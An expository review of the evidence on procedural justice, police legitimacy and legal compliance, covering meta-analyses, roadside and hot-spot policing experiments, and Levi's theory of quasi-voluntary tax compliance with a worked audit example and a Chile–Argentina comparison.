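Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 196 effect sizes from 95 samples in 64 studies. They included research on the police, courts, prisons and tax offices. Some of the studies followed the same people over time.

| Correlation between | All studies | Longitudinal studies |
|---|---|---|
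| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

People who think the authorities are fair are thus much more likely to think them legitimate, but only slightly more likely to obey the law. Perceived fairness explains about 22% of the variance in legitimacy, while legitimacy explains only 2% of the variance in compliance (each figure is the square of the correlation).

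Tyler argues that deterrence is weak, partly on the grounds that perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variance in drug use in MacCoun's review. Legitimacy looks no stronger by that standard. It also explains about 5% of the variance in longitudinal studies, or a little under 4% after Walters and Bolger adjust for the possibility that weak results went unpublished. The studies covered different offences and people, so these numbers can't show which motive is stronger. But because both shares are similarly low, low explained variance is a poor argument for preferring legitimacy to deterrence.

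Individual surveys vary widely around these averages. In a survey of 937 adults in England that Jonathan Jackson and colleagues published in 2012, fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.49, which is close to the average. But compliance correlated at 0.14 with fairness and at only 0.10 with legitimacy. Those figures alone don't suggest that legitimacy is the more direct cause of compliance.

To test whether fairness affects compliance through legitimacy, Walters and Bolger estimated the links among all three together. In the full set of studies, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.455 standard deviations in legitimacy, and a rise of one standard deviation in legitimacy went with a rise of 0.115 in compliance. Multiplying these gives an effect through legitimacy of about 0.05. The direct effect of fairness on compliance, with legitimacy held constant,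 was also about 0.05, so legitimacy accounted for roughly half of the relationship.

The longitudinal studies fit Tyler's model better. The effect through legitimacy was about 0.07 and the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if fair treatment increases compliance only by making authorities seem legitimate. But this estimate used just 12 samples, and only five measured all three correlations. The link between legitimacy and compliance was also stronger in the longitudinal studies than in those that measured everything at once, although correlations normally weaken over time. Walters and Bolger want to see this result replicated.

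One of the longitudinal studies fits poorly with the model's first link, from fair treatment to belief in legitimacy. Walters followed young men with long histories of delinquency and found that their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their perception of fairness at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy at 19. This may be because men who already accept the authority of the police give officers the benefit of the doubt, while those who reject it resent even courteous treatment.

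Walters also noticed that the questions about legitimacy resembled a reversed version of a scale psychologists use to measure hostility to authority. If both measure much the same thing, "legitimacy" may predict offending because it reflects a fairly stable part of a person's outlook, whether or not that person has a considered belief about who has the right to rule.

### Whether surveys measure duty

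Many surveys measure legitimacy by asking people whether they would defer to the police, but the answers are hard to interpret. In *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked residents of Guangzhou in southern China whether they would comply with police decisions even if they did not fully agree with them. Residents who feel a duty to obey would say yes, but so would those who fear arrest or think that arguing with the police is pointless.

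Bottoms and Tankebe object to much of the research on legitimacy on the grounds that people may report an obligation to obey because they feel powerless. A researcher who counts every reported obligation as belief in legitimacy will therefore mistake some resigned obedience for consent. The error could be worst under the harshest governments, whose subjects have the most reason to feel they have no choice.

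Asking whether people *should* obey, instead of whether they would, removes some of the ambiguity. But "should" can also express prudence, as in "you should never argue with a man holding a gun." Lu and colleagues cite a newer scale that measures moral obligation and obedience under coercion separately, and research confirming that the two are distinct.

Including other attitudes in the measure of legitimacy can also make it overlap with the measure of fair treatment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define legitimacy as a sense of obligation combined with trust and confidence in the authorities. Trustworthy motives are also one of the four parts of procedural justice. If a survey asks about trust under both headings, the two scores will rise and fall together even if fair treatment creates no sense of duty. The correlation of 0.47 between fairness and legitimacy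 may therefore partly reflect overlapping questions. This objection applies less to the much weaker correlation between legitimacy and compliance, because reporting an offence is clearly different from expressing trust.

Some researchers treat fair procedures as part of legitimacy itself. They have little reason to ask whether fairness causes legitimacy, so they ask whether the two together lead to a sense of obligation. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same respondents' answers and disagree about whether a link between fairness and legitimacy is causal or simply follows from how legitimacy was defined.

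### Tests outside rich democracies

Hamilton suspected that Tyler's model might apply only to politically and economically stable democracies. Tyler had argued that authorities can keep public support through hard times by following fair procedures. Hamilton doubted that this would work on people who were short of food, even if they could complain freely. She pointed out that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about unjust outcomes rather than unjust procedures, which Tyler had acknowledged.

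A survey of 600 Nigerian adults by Oluwagbenga Akinlabi and Kristina Murphy gives some support to her suspicion. They asked whether people comply because they see the police as legitimate or out of "dull compulsion". According to the correlations that Walters and Bolger list, people who thought the police were fair were considerably more likely to intend to comply, with a correlation of 0.40. But legitimacy had a correlation of only 0.07 with both fairness and compliance. So fairness may have mattered in Nigeria, but belief in the right of the police to rule can explain hardly any of its relationship with compliance.

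This result would appear if many Nigerians reported an obligation out of resignation, because resignation doesn't depend on how fairly the police behave. It would also appear if the questions on legitimacy measured it poorly. Another study by Akinlabi, of 305 Nigerian secondary-school students, found a different pattern. Compliance had a correlation of −0.06 with fairness and 0.15 with legitimacy, the latter about the same as the average in all countries. Neither study settles how legitimacy works in Nigeria, let alone in poorer countries generally.

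The link between fairness and legitimacy appears in many places with very different governments. It was 0.54 in a Ghanaian survey and 0.42 among Chinese secondary-school students. The meta-analysis of 123 policing studies found that the link was stronger in more developed countries, but Walters and Bolger found no significant difference between North America, Europe and the rest of the world. They did find that the link between legitimacy and compliance was strongest in North America, where much of the early research took place.

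Wealth and democracy don't neatly explain where that second link is weak. In Walters and Bolger's data, which include 27 countries from the 2010 European Social Survey, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was 0.17 in both Ireland and Spain, 0.04 in both Finland and Russia, and −0.01 in Ukraine. If people reported a duty to obey mainly because they feared the state, Finland and Russia would probably differ more. But all these correlations are small, so differences between particular countries may be partly due to chance.

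The Guangzhou study suggests that people in some places may care more about what the police achieve than about how they treat people. Lu and colleagues surveyed 1,899 residents face to face in 72 neighbourhoods in late 2024. They measured legitimacy with questions about respect for the police, support for their work and shared values, along with the question about complying despite disagreement. The average score was 4.0 out of 5. Legitimacy was most strongly related to how capable residents thought the police were, followed by overall satisfaction with the police and the perceived effectiveness of patrols and checks. It was more weakly, but still significantly, related to fair procedures and fair outcomes.

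The survey's comparison of fairness and performance was uneven, though. Five questions measured capability, including whether the police mediated disputes well and gave victims enough emotional support, which many people would regard as part of fair treatment. Only two questions, on courtesy and impartiality, measured procedural justice, and neither covered whether the police let people speak. Overall satisfaction with the police is also close to the respect that the researchers counted as part of legitimacy.

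Police had stopped about 29% of the sample to check their identity cards, and these residents tended to regard the police as less legitimate. This fits Tyler's view that personal encounters matter, but Lu and colleagues did not ask how officers behaved during the stops. They also did not measure lawbreaking, so their results concern where legitimacy comes from, not whether it leads people in Guangzhou to obey.

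## Whether fairer treatment reduces law-breaking

People who regard the police as fair tend to obey the law slightly more, but this does not show whether crime would fall if officers became fairer. Nagin and Cody Telep, another criminologist, addressed this question in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13, 2017). They agreed that people who perceive fair treatment usually think the police are legitimate, and that perceived legitimacy usually goes with compliance. But they argued that nobody had established that a policy of treating people more fairly would change either perceived legitimacy or compliance. The same volume included a reply from Tyler.

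Perceived legitimacy could instead influence perceived fairness, as it seemed to among the delinquent young men Walters followed. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, note that people's own behaviour may also affect both beliefs. For example, a man the police have arrested three times for shoplifting has reasons to think them unfair that his law-abiding neighbour doesn't.

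Fairness, legitimacy and compliance could also share a cause. Someone whose parents taught him to respect authority may grow up to trust police officers and to obey the law, even if neither causes the other. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* notes that researchers have often treated the correlation between fairness and legitimacy as unequivocal evidence that fairness creates legitimacy. The paper re-examines that correlation while allowing for stable common causes of this kind.

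Tyler conceded in his reply that there was little research on these questions within policing. He argued that his model was plausible anyway, because large literatures in social psychology and management suggested that training can change how officers behave, that the police can adopt practices the public will see as fairer, and that reorganising departments can motivate officers to treat people better. None of these claims is about crime. He also valued policing by consent because it encourages people to cooperate and to get involved in their communities, which would be worth having even if offending did not fall. Nagin and Telep welcomed his concession. They thought the main remaining dispute was about what to tell policymakers, and that policymakers should be told plainly that the evidence was weak.

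Nagin and Telep (2020) replied in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that their objection was more fundamental than the lack of the right experiment, which some readers had taken to be their complaint. People form their views of the police over a lifetime, influenced by history, culture, community and family. A 40-year-old driver has heard her parents' stories about the police and watched how officers treat her neighbours, so one courteous stop may change her mind very little.

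Nagin and Telep also expect fair treatment to do little to reduce predatory crimes against people and property, because the laws against these crimes have an enduring legitimacy of their own. This argument is much weaker for offences such as speeding, which many people do not consider immoral. Nagin and Telep think fair treatment has value whether or not it reduces crime.

If people form their opinions of the law over decades, experiments can provide only limited evidence against Tyler. A trial lasting a few months could find no change in legitimacy even though a generation of fair policing would produce one. Randomised experiments are still the best way to test the individual links in his theory, because chance decides who receives the fairer treatment, regardless of their upbringing or earlier opinions.

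### Two roadside experiments

The first randomised field trial took place at roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, where police may breath-test drivers at random. In an ordinary test, which took about 30 seconds, an officer asked the driver to blow into a breathalyser and let her go if the result was negative. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to either the usual procedure or a scripted one. Under the script, officers explained the operation, invited questions, handed out a community newsletter and thanked drivers for something they were doing right, such as wearing a seatbelt. The scripted test took about a minute and a half, according to the University of Queensland.

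Drivers who got the longer, scripted version were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported more compliance during the encounter, by 0.07 standard deviations. These differences are small. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver from the scripted group would report more satisfaction than one from the ordinary group about 55% of the time, and more compliance about 52% of the time. If there were no difference between the groups, both figures would be 50%. The project manager, Sarah Bennett, nonetheless said that such a short interaction could have "a dramatic effect" on how people see the legitimacy of the police.

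Only about 13% of the drivers who received a questionnaire returned it, and the compliance they reported was with the officer at the car window. Mazerolle and colleagues did not check whether the drivers drank and drove less in the following months, so the trial is evidence about attitudes and not about law-breaking.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the Queensland result in Scotland during a road safety campaign over Christmas. They grouped the country's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and randomly chose which unit in each pair would change its approach. Officers in those units received a list of messages to work into every stop, and a leaflet for drivers. Drivers in both groups filled in questionnaires before and after the change, so the two groups' trends could be compared.

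Satisfaction with the stops rose by 0.12 points on the researchers' scale in the units that carried on as usual and fell by 0.09 in the units with the new messages. The new approach thus appeared to lower satisfaction by 0.21 points and perceived fairness by 0.19 points. It had no significant effect on legitimacy.

MacQueen and Bradford describe the effect on drivers' impressions as detrimental, but the evidence of harm is weak. Only two of the seven outcomes were significant, and only at the 10% level, so both results could well be due to chance. Drivers returned 816 of 12,431 questionnaires, and only 176 of those returned came from the experimental units after the change. The trial still gives good reason to doubt that the Queensland method works everywhere.

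One likely reason for the different results is that Scottish officers were already doing much of what the researchers wanted. The Queensland trial compared a fair procedure with an abrupt one, but in the Scottish trial both groups of drivers had a friendly conversation, and the only difference was that one group's included a checklist. Scottish officers could not test drivers at random, so they had to explain each stop, and many tried to reassure people who were worried. On every question about the stop, at least 80% of drivers answered positively.

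The officers may also have resented the checklist. MacQueen and Bradford's follow-up, *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016), reports nine group interviews with the units that had used it. The eight regional forces had merged into one national force a few months before the trial, and officers felt the organisation was treating them unjustly. Instructions had reached many of them only through a chain of superiors. Some misunderstood the study's purpose, and some did not carry out parts of it. If officers had only ignored the instructions, their stops should have gone on as before, and drivers' opinions should have improved as they did elsewhere. MacQueen and Bradford therefore suggest that the trial itself may have worsened officers' mood, which drivers then noticed.

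If that is right, the Scottish study mostly tested whether a police force can make its officers fairer by sending them instructions. It provides little evidence about how drivers would respond to officers who had become fairer.

### Experiments on opinions of the police

Mazerolle and colleagues also examined the wider evidence in a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They included any police intervention that used at least one element of procedural justice. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* appears to summarise the same results, from 28 studies with 40 evaluations.

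| Outcome | Odds ratio | Evaluations | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived procedural justice | 1.47 | 14 | Yes |
| Compliance and cooperation | 1.62 | 8 | Yes |
| Satisfaction and confidence | 1.75 | 29 | Yes |
| Perceived legitimacy | 1.58 | 7 | No (*p* = 0.148) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the intervention improved the outcome. For example, if half of people would normally comply or cooperate, an odds ratio of 1.62 would raise the share to about 62%. The review is inconclusive only on legitimacy, where the estimate is about as large as the others but too imprecise to rule out no effect. It therefore shows neither that fair policing leaves legitimacy unchanged nor that legitimacy is what makes people comply. The table combines compliance and cooperation in one row, although someone might become more willing to report a burglary without becoming any less willing to speed.

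Other experiments suggest that legitimacy can rise, at least for a while. In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019) randomly chose residents of New Haven, Connecticut, for a friendly visit from a uniformed officer who had no enforcement purpose. The visits improved people's attitudes to the police, including their belief that the police are legitimate, and the improvement was still measurable after three weeks. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that a lifetime of influences makes one encounter irrelevant. But a friendly visit is very different from a stop that might end in a fine, and the researchers measured attitudes rather than offences.

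Vignette experiments, in which participants read about an encounter instead of having one, produce larger differences. In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, a study with about 300 participants, those who read about fair officers gave the police an average legitimacy score of 3.28, compared with 2.80 among those who read about unfair ones, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The design rules out reverse causation, because participants' earlier opinions could not affect which story they read.

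These results probably exaggerate what police reform could achieve. Vignette studies compare fair treatment with clearly unfair treatment, while studies of training courses usually compare somewhat fairer officers with ordinary ones, most of whom are civil most of the time. Vignette participants also answer the questions straight after reading the story, when nothing else about the police is on their minds.

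Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber used a laboratory experiment instead of relying on stated opinions. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (2015), participants playing citizens decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and a participant playing the authority could pick one of them to punish. The other citizens then chose whether to help or hinder the authority. When citizens could see clearly what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help one on a fixed salary than one who kept the penalties, even when the researchers held the citizens' own financial incentives constant. This fits Tyler's view that people care about an official's motives, but the experiment measured cooperation with an authority rather than compliance.

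### From legitimacy to law-breaking

The link from legitimacy to compliance is the hardest to test. Researchers can randomly assign how an officer behaves, but not whether people believe he has the right to give orders. They can only try to change that belief indirectly, and their methods may also change behaviour in other ways. After a pleasant conversation with an officer, a driver may slow down because she is in a good mood, or because he reminded her that the road was icy.

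Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, used causal mediation analysis to get around this problem. The method divides the effect of fair treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate step, such as legitimacy, and a part that does not. He applied it to the Scottish data and to several experiments with online participants in Britain and the United States. He concluded that fair treatment increased compliance with the law by strengthening people's sense of a duty to obey, and increased their willingness to cooperate by strengthening their belief that the police share their values. He also found that fair treatment affected legitimacy by giving people a greater sense of personal power, not by changing their social identity. This fits Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control better than Lind and Tyler's emphasis on standing.

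Pósch regards most of his evidence as consistent with procedural justice theory, and it is the most direct support for the later links. That support depends on the assumption that nothing else influences both people's sense of duty to obey and their compliance. The experiments can't guarantee this, because they randomized which participants met a fair officer but not which of them then felt a stronger duty to obey. If the participants who felt that duty were also more conscientious, their conscientiousness could explain why they reported more compliance.

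*Do Fair Procedures Matter?* (Paternoster and colleagues, 1997) looked at real offences, using interviews with men whom the Milwaukee police had arrested for assaulting their partners. Those who thought the police had treated them fairly were less likely to assault a partner again. Their rate of repeat violence was as low as that of suspects whom the police had only warned. If fairness caused this difference, it would be a serious problem for Nagin and Telep, who expect fair treatment not to affect crimes like assault.

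But the Milwaukee experiment studied by Paternoster and colleagues randomised only whether officers arrested or warned a suspect, not how fairly they treated him. A man who was sober and calm when the police arrived probably got more patient treatment than one who was drunk and violent, and he may also have been less likely to attack his partner again. Statistical controls can reduce this problem only if they measure such differences well.

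Even if legitimacy causes compliance, a modest improvement in legitimacy might not visibly reduce crime. When Walters and Bolger pooled studies of the two, the correlation was strongest in longitudinal studies, at 0.23. If that correlation were entirely causal, a training course that raised legitimacy by a fifth of a standard deviation would raise compliance by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation (0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046), which few trials could detect. So if crime falls noticeably after officers receive such training, that is some reason to suspect another mechanism.

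### The three-city trial

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative experiment. It covered 120 crime hot spots, each a single residential block, with 40 each in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. For nine months in each city, officers trained in procedural justice patrolled a randomly chosen half of the hot spots, and officers without the training patrolled the other half. Telep had earlier co-written the critique of Tyler's model.

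Only 28 officers took part. The researchers paired them by background and experience, then randomly chose one of each pair for a 40-hour course over five days. The course covered the four parts of procedural justice and the historical reasons some communities distrust the police. These officers also practised in role-plays and had a refresher session after about three months. The other officers got half a day of training on patrolling hot spots. The two groups spent similar amounts of time at their sites, so any difference in crime should not be due to one group being more visible.

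Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and recorded 508 interactions with the public. Trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice overall. They did better on voice, neutrality and respect, but the improvement in trustworthy motives was not statistically significant. They were also disrespectful less often, although disrespect was rare in both groups. These results are much better evidence of a change in behaviour than a survey of what officers learned, and they contrast with the failure in Scotland, where most officers got a briefing and a card to carry.

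Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Compared with residents of the other streets, residents of the streets they patrolled became less likely to say that the police harassed people on their block or used too much force. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations for harassment and 0.34 for force. The result for force is less secure because it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-tailed test. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction.

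Both groups of streets had averaged 18.4 recorded crimes in the six months before the trial. During the nine months of patrols, the streets with trained officers averaged 26.1 and the others 30.6. After adjusting for city and earlier crime, Weisburd and colleagues estimated that crime was 14% lower where the officers had taken the course. In the six months after the trial it was about 10% lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

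The 14% difference may partly reflect how the police recorded crime, because officers who make more arrests tend to write up more crimes. If an untrained officer searched a man and arrested him for carrying drugs, the street gained a recorded crime that a trained officer might never have discovered. Residents' calls to the police about crime, which avoid this problem, were 9% lower on the streets with trained officers, but this could easily be chance. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the difference in recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. That is a reasonable answer, though the effect in a single city is estimated from only 40 streets.

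The small number of officers is another reason for caution. The crime analysis treats the 120 hot spots as separate cases, but in each city the same four to six officers patrolled all 20 hot spots in their group. One unusually aggressive or gifted officer could therefore have affected the results at many of them.

### Less crime without more legitimacy

According to Tyler's model, residents should have noticed the fairer treatment and come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues interviewed about seven residents per street before the trial and aimed for the same number afterwards, asking twelve questions about procedural justice and eleven about legitimacy. They found no significant difference in either between streets where officers had taken the course and streets where they had not. On a four-point scale, residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police on their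 own block fell by 0.015 points where officers had taken the course and rose by 0.012 where they had not. Belief in the legitimacy of the police across the city changed by similarly tiny amounts, but rose where officers had taken the course and fell where they had not.

Tyler's later review incorrectly says that legitimacy rose in this trial. The National Policing Institute's *Enhancing Procedural Justice in Hot Spots Policing*, a summary otherwise favourable to the training, also states that residents' perceptions of trust and legitimacy did not change. The mistake is easy to make because opinions about harassment and force did improve. But residents can notice that officers have stopped harassing their neighbours without concluding that they ought to obey the police.

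Recorded crime fell in the trial, but people's belief in the legitimacy of the police did not measurably increase, as it would have to if fair treatment reduced crime by strengthening that belief. The trial therefore supports the training without confirming that it works through legitimacy. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support Tyler's overall model.

The trial does not refute that model either. Trained officers provided only about half of the police time on their streets, and other officers still answered emergency calls there, so residents may well have dealt with untrained officers. The National Policing Institute reports that people who had dealt with trained officers rated them as fairer, although the samples were small in two of the cities. The trial might also have missed a small improvement. Weisburd and colleagues calculated that it could detect effects of about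 0.2 standard deviations or more, and the gain in satisfaction in Queensland was slightly smaller than that.

Also, the residents who answered the survey were probably not the ones committing crimes, and some offenders will have come from other streets. If the training had changed the opinions of a few persistent offenders, crime could have fallen without any change in the average resident's view of the police.

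The other possible explanations don't involve legitimacy. Officers who start fewer confrontations may provoke fewer offences, such as assaults on police. Residents who are less afraid of harassment may spend more time outside, where their presence discourages thieves. Both are guesses, and the trial can't distinguish between them.

The three-city trial also can't separate how officers treated people from what they decided to do. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, distinguishes how police treat someone during a stop from whether they should have stopped him at all. In Chicago, Superintendent Garry McCarthy had officers trained in procedural justice while recorded street stops roughly tripled. In Milwaukee, Chief Edward Flynn also wanted more stops, but told officers to give warnings instead of tickets or arrests where they could. In the three-city trial, officers became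 more polite and also made far fewer arrests, and the researchers had told them to build trust as well as reduce crime. Residents may have been responding mainly to the lower number of arrests. If so, a department that taught courtesy but kept arresting as many people might see no benefit.

### A verdict on each link

The experiments support the early links in Tyler's model better than the later ones.

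| Claim | Experimental evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes officers fairer | Blind observers saw an improvement after a five-day course, while written instructions appear to have backfired in Scotland | Well supported for intensive training |
| People notice fairer treatment | Drivers in Queensland did, and so did people who dealt with trained officers in the three cities, but residents in general did not | Supported for people who experience it |
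| Fairer treatment increases legitimacy | Vignettes and friendly visits increased it, but the Scottish and three-city trials did not, and the pooled estimate is inconclusive | Possible in the short term, unproven for police reform |
| Greater legitimacy reduces law-breaking | Pósch found an effect on compliance, but it depends on an assumption he could not test fully | Unproven |
| Training in fairness reduces crime by some route | Weisburd and colleagues found a fall in recorded crime, but no significant fall in calls | Promising, but needs repeating |

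A better test of the later links would randomly vary how the police treated people and then follow those people for several years. It would measure their belief in legitimacy before measuring their offences, and count those offences without relying on reports by the officers in the experiment. There would still be some doubt about whether the belief caused the change in behaviour, but the test would show whether the two changed in the expected order.

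A police chief can decide on training without waiting for that study. Officers in the three cities treated people better and made far fewer arrests, and there was no sign that crime rose as a result. These findings are a good reason to train officers in procedural justice, but they don't show that people who are treated more fairly will keep obeying the law when the patrols leave.

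## How willing compliance depends on the ruler and on other citizens

A taxpayer may think the tax office is fair and polite and still refuse to pay because she is sure hardly anyone else pays. Tyler's model concerns how authorities treat people, so it mostly leaves out this reason for breaking a rule. The behaviour of other taxpayers is central to Levi's theory in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which she applied to tax systems from republican Rome to twentieth-century Australia.

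### A ruler who wants revenue

Levi assumes that rulers try to collect as much revenue as they can, which is why she calls them "predatory". How much they can collect depends on their bargaining power, their transaction costs and how far ahead they look.

A ruler's bargaining power depends on how much he needs from other people and how much they need from him. A king who relies on merchants for loans can't tax them as heavily as he taxes peasants. Transaction costs are the costs of agreeing on a tax, finding out what people owe and catching those who don't pay. Customs officers at a harbour can count the barrels coming off a ship, but finding out what a doctor earns is much harder. According to *A predatory democracy?*, the taxes classical Athens chose and the way it organised them helped keep these costs down.

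How much a ruler takes from his subjects depends partly on how far ahead he looks. Suppose he can take 60 sacks of grain from a village once, leaving nothing to plant, or 20 sacks every year. If he expects to lose power after two years, he does better by seizing the 60, since two years of taxes would bring him only 40. If he expects to rule for ten years, he does better with the yearly tax, which brings him 200. Economists say that an impatient ruler has a high discount rate.

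The assumption that rulers maximise revenue is open to doubt. César Rodríguez criticises it in *Interrogations #3 with EOW comments* (Benson, 2002), a set of graduate seminar memos annotated by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. He argues that rulers care most about staying in power, and that a ruler who depends on rich supporters may stay there by cutting taxes. Levi could reply that such a ruler still wants revenue but has lost bargaining power. Rodríguez answers that some politicians choose tax cuts to win power in the first place. He seems to be right, but this hardly weakens Levi's account of why people pay, since a ruler who wants less revenue still has to get people to pay it.

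### Paying on two conditions

A ruler can't inspect every household, so he needs most people to pay taxes without being checked. Levi thinks he gets this through quasi-voluntary compliance. As quoted in *Tax Evasion and the Rule of Law in Latin America* (Bergman 2009), she calls payment voluntary because taxpayers choose to pay, and quasi-voluntary "because the noncompliant are subject to coercion" if the government catches them. A donation to charity doesn't qualify, because nobody punishes people who give nothing. A tax that an employer deducts from wages hardly qualifies either, since the worker has no choice.

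Levi argues that taxpayers choose to pay if they expect both the ruler and other taxpayers to keep their side of the bargain. "No one prefers to be a sucker," she writes. A woman might gladly pay her share of a new bridge but refuse if she thought her neighbours would pay nothing, because her money would either be wasted or give them a bridge for free.

Punishment is therefore part of quasi-voluntary compliance. A tax audit deters people who would otherwise cheat, and it also reassures those who are willing to pay as long as others do. Levi and colleagues accept that fear of detection may influence a taxpayer, but they put more weight on the taxpayer's belief that the government will catch and punish other people who evade.

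Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, argues that central government can create trust between individuals, and that coercion is critical to this. Levi agrees with many anthropologists and political theorists that government can also destroy such trust, but only thinks that it sometimes does. The paper measures trust by how little effort people put into checking up on each other. A shopkeeper who relies on tax inspectors, for example, doesn't need to find out whether the shop across the road declares its sales.

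Levi also contrasts her view of trust with Tyler's. He traces trust to social bonds, while she and the political theorist Russell Hardin trace it to "encapsulated interest", meaning that the trusted person has an incentive to do what others rely on him to do. The two views lead to different predictions about compliance. Suppose a newspaper reveals that half the businesses in a town pay no tax. A shopkeeper who pays out of a felt duty to obey will keep paying, since his duty doesn't depend on what other businesses do. One who pays quasi-voluntarily may stop, even if the inspectors have always treated him with respect.

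Most populations probably contain both kinds of people, and Gächter and colleagues found some of each in the traffic-light experiment. Levi has also moved closer to Tyler's view. By 2019 she was describing quasi-voluntary compliance as the result of both confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. This is more realistic than her original account of strategic taxpayers, but it makes her theory harder to test against Tyler's.

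### A town of 100 taxpayers

Suppose a town has 100 taxpayers. Twenty always pay. Sixty are conditional payers, who pay only if they expect at least 90 people to pay, counting themselves. The other 20 are holdouts, who pay only if the government audits them.

Without audits, the 20 holdouts never pay, so at most 80 people do. The conditional payers may be hopeful at first and pay for a year. Once they learn that only 80 people paid, they stop, and only 20 people keep paying, even though most of the town was willing to pay.

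Now suppose the government audits all 20 holdouts, so that 40 people pay regardless of what anyone expects. If the conditional payers expect at least 90 people to pay, they pay too, which brings the total to 100. If they expect fewer than 90, they don't pay, and only 40 people do. Either way, their expectation is correct. Both outcomes are equilibria, which means that nobody has a reason to change what they do as long as everyone else carries on as before.

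| Audits | What conditional payers expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 90 will pay | 80 pay at first, then 20 |
| None | Fewer than 90 will pay | 20 pay |
| All 20 holdouts | At least 90 will pay | 100 pay |
| All 20 holdouts | Fewer than 90 will pay | 40 pay |

The town needs both enforcement and confidence that others will pay. Without audits, that confidence lasts only until people find out about the holdouts. Audits in a pessimistic town bring in only the holdouts, so 20 audits add 20 payers, compared with 80 in a confident town.

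A confident town needs only ten of the 20 audits to keep the conditional payers paying, because 20 + 60 + 10 = 90. With nine audits, at most 89 people pay, so the conditional payers drop out and the total falls to 29. Cutting the number of audits from 20 to 10 loses the government only ten payers, but cutting one more loses it 61. The small effect of the earlier cuts would give the government little warning of this drop.

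It takes much more enforcement to escape the bad equilibrium than to stay in the good one. If the government can't talk people out of their pessimism, it has to audit 49 of the conditional payers as well as the 20 holdouts. That makes 89 payers. Each of the other 11 conditional payers would then be the 90th, so they start paying once they expect those 89 to keep paying. After that, the government can stop auditing the 49, provided everyone still expects the others to pay.

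The example probably exaggerates the need for confidence, because all 60 conditional payers have the same threshold. Suppose instead that one of them would pay if at least 41 people did, another if at least 42 did, and so on up to 100. Audits of the holdouts would then be enough. With 40 people already paying, the person with a threshold of 41 would join them, then the person with a threshold of 42, and so on until the whole town was paying. So how much confidence a government needs to build before it can rely on audits depends on how people's thresholds are spread.

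The example also assumes that the conditional payers trust the government. If they found out officials were stealing the money, they might stop paying no matter how many others paid. Payment would then fall to 40 even if the government audited every holdout.

### Two historical tax systems

Levi's study of Britain's first income tax, introduced in 1799, illustrates the importance of trust in the ruler. Levi and colleagues write that the tax became possible only once people believed the money would reach the public coffers and not private pockets. The case fits the theory, but Britain was also at war with France and badly needed money. We can't tell from the timing alone how much of the public's acceptance came from honest administration and how much from the emergency.

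Australia in the 1970s illustrates why other taxpayers' behavior matters. Workers had their estimated tax withheld from their pay, while the well-off could evade tax easily, and the workers protested against the system. Levi later cited the case as evidence that trust in the fairness of a tax system can be fragile.

The Australian workers could not easily stop paying, however, because the tax was withheld from their wages. Their protests are good evidence that people resent paying when others don't, but weaker evidence that this resentment lowers compliance. A government that relied on withholding could lose most taxpayers' confidence with little change in its revenue from wages.

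Distrust of the ruler and of other taxpayers can also develop together. When the French minister Turgot drew up a plan to reform rural administration in 1775, he worried that taxpayers would reject it. He thought the unequal tax burden had made them too distrustful of the government and each other.

### Similar enforcement with different results

Chile and Argentina look rather like the two possible outcomes in the town with audits. Bergman studied them using six surveys, the tax records of more than 30,000 people and a laboratory experiment with students. The countries had similar tax structures, rates and enforcement mechanisms, but more than 85% of Argentine taxpayers admitted to cheating in the previous year, compared with less than 20% in Chile. About 22% of the value-added tax due in Chile went unpaid in the 1990s, compared with between 35% and 50% in Argentina.

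Bergman argues that enforcement works better where most people already comply. Inspectors in Chile have fewer cheats to pursue, and each one they catch helps convince everyone else that cheating is unusual. In Argentina, honest taxpayers see many others cheating, so they start to cheat too. He also argues that people seldom reconsider their habits from one year to the next, which would help keep compliance high in Chile and low in Argentina.

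Chile's tax authority may have just been better at its job, a simpler explanation that is hard to rule out. Levi and colleagues mention this possibility, citing an earlier article by Bergman. In his book, Bergman rejects it as an explanation of Argentina's problem, because Argentina had put more resources into fighting evasion and its auditors were just as capable. His comparison shows that similar enforcement can go with very different levels of compliance. But because the two countries differ in many ways, it does not show that expectations about other taxpayers caused the difference.

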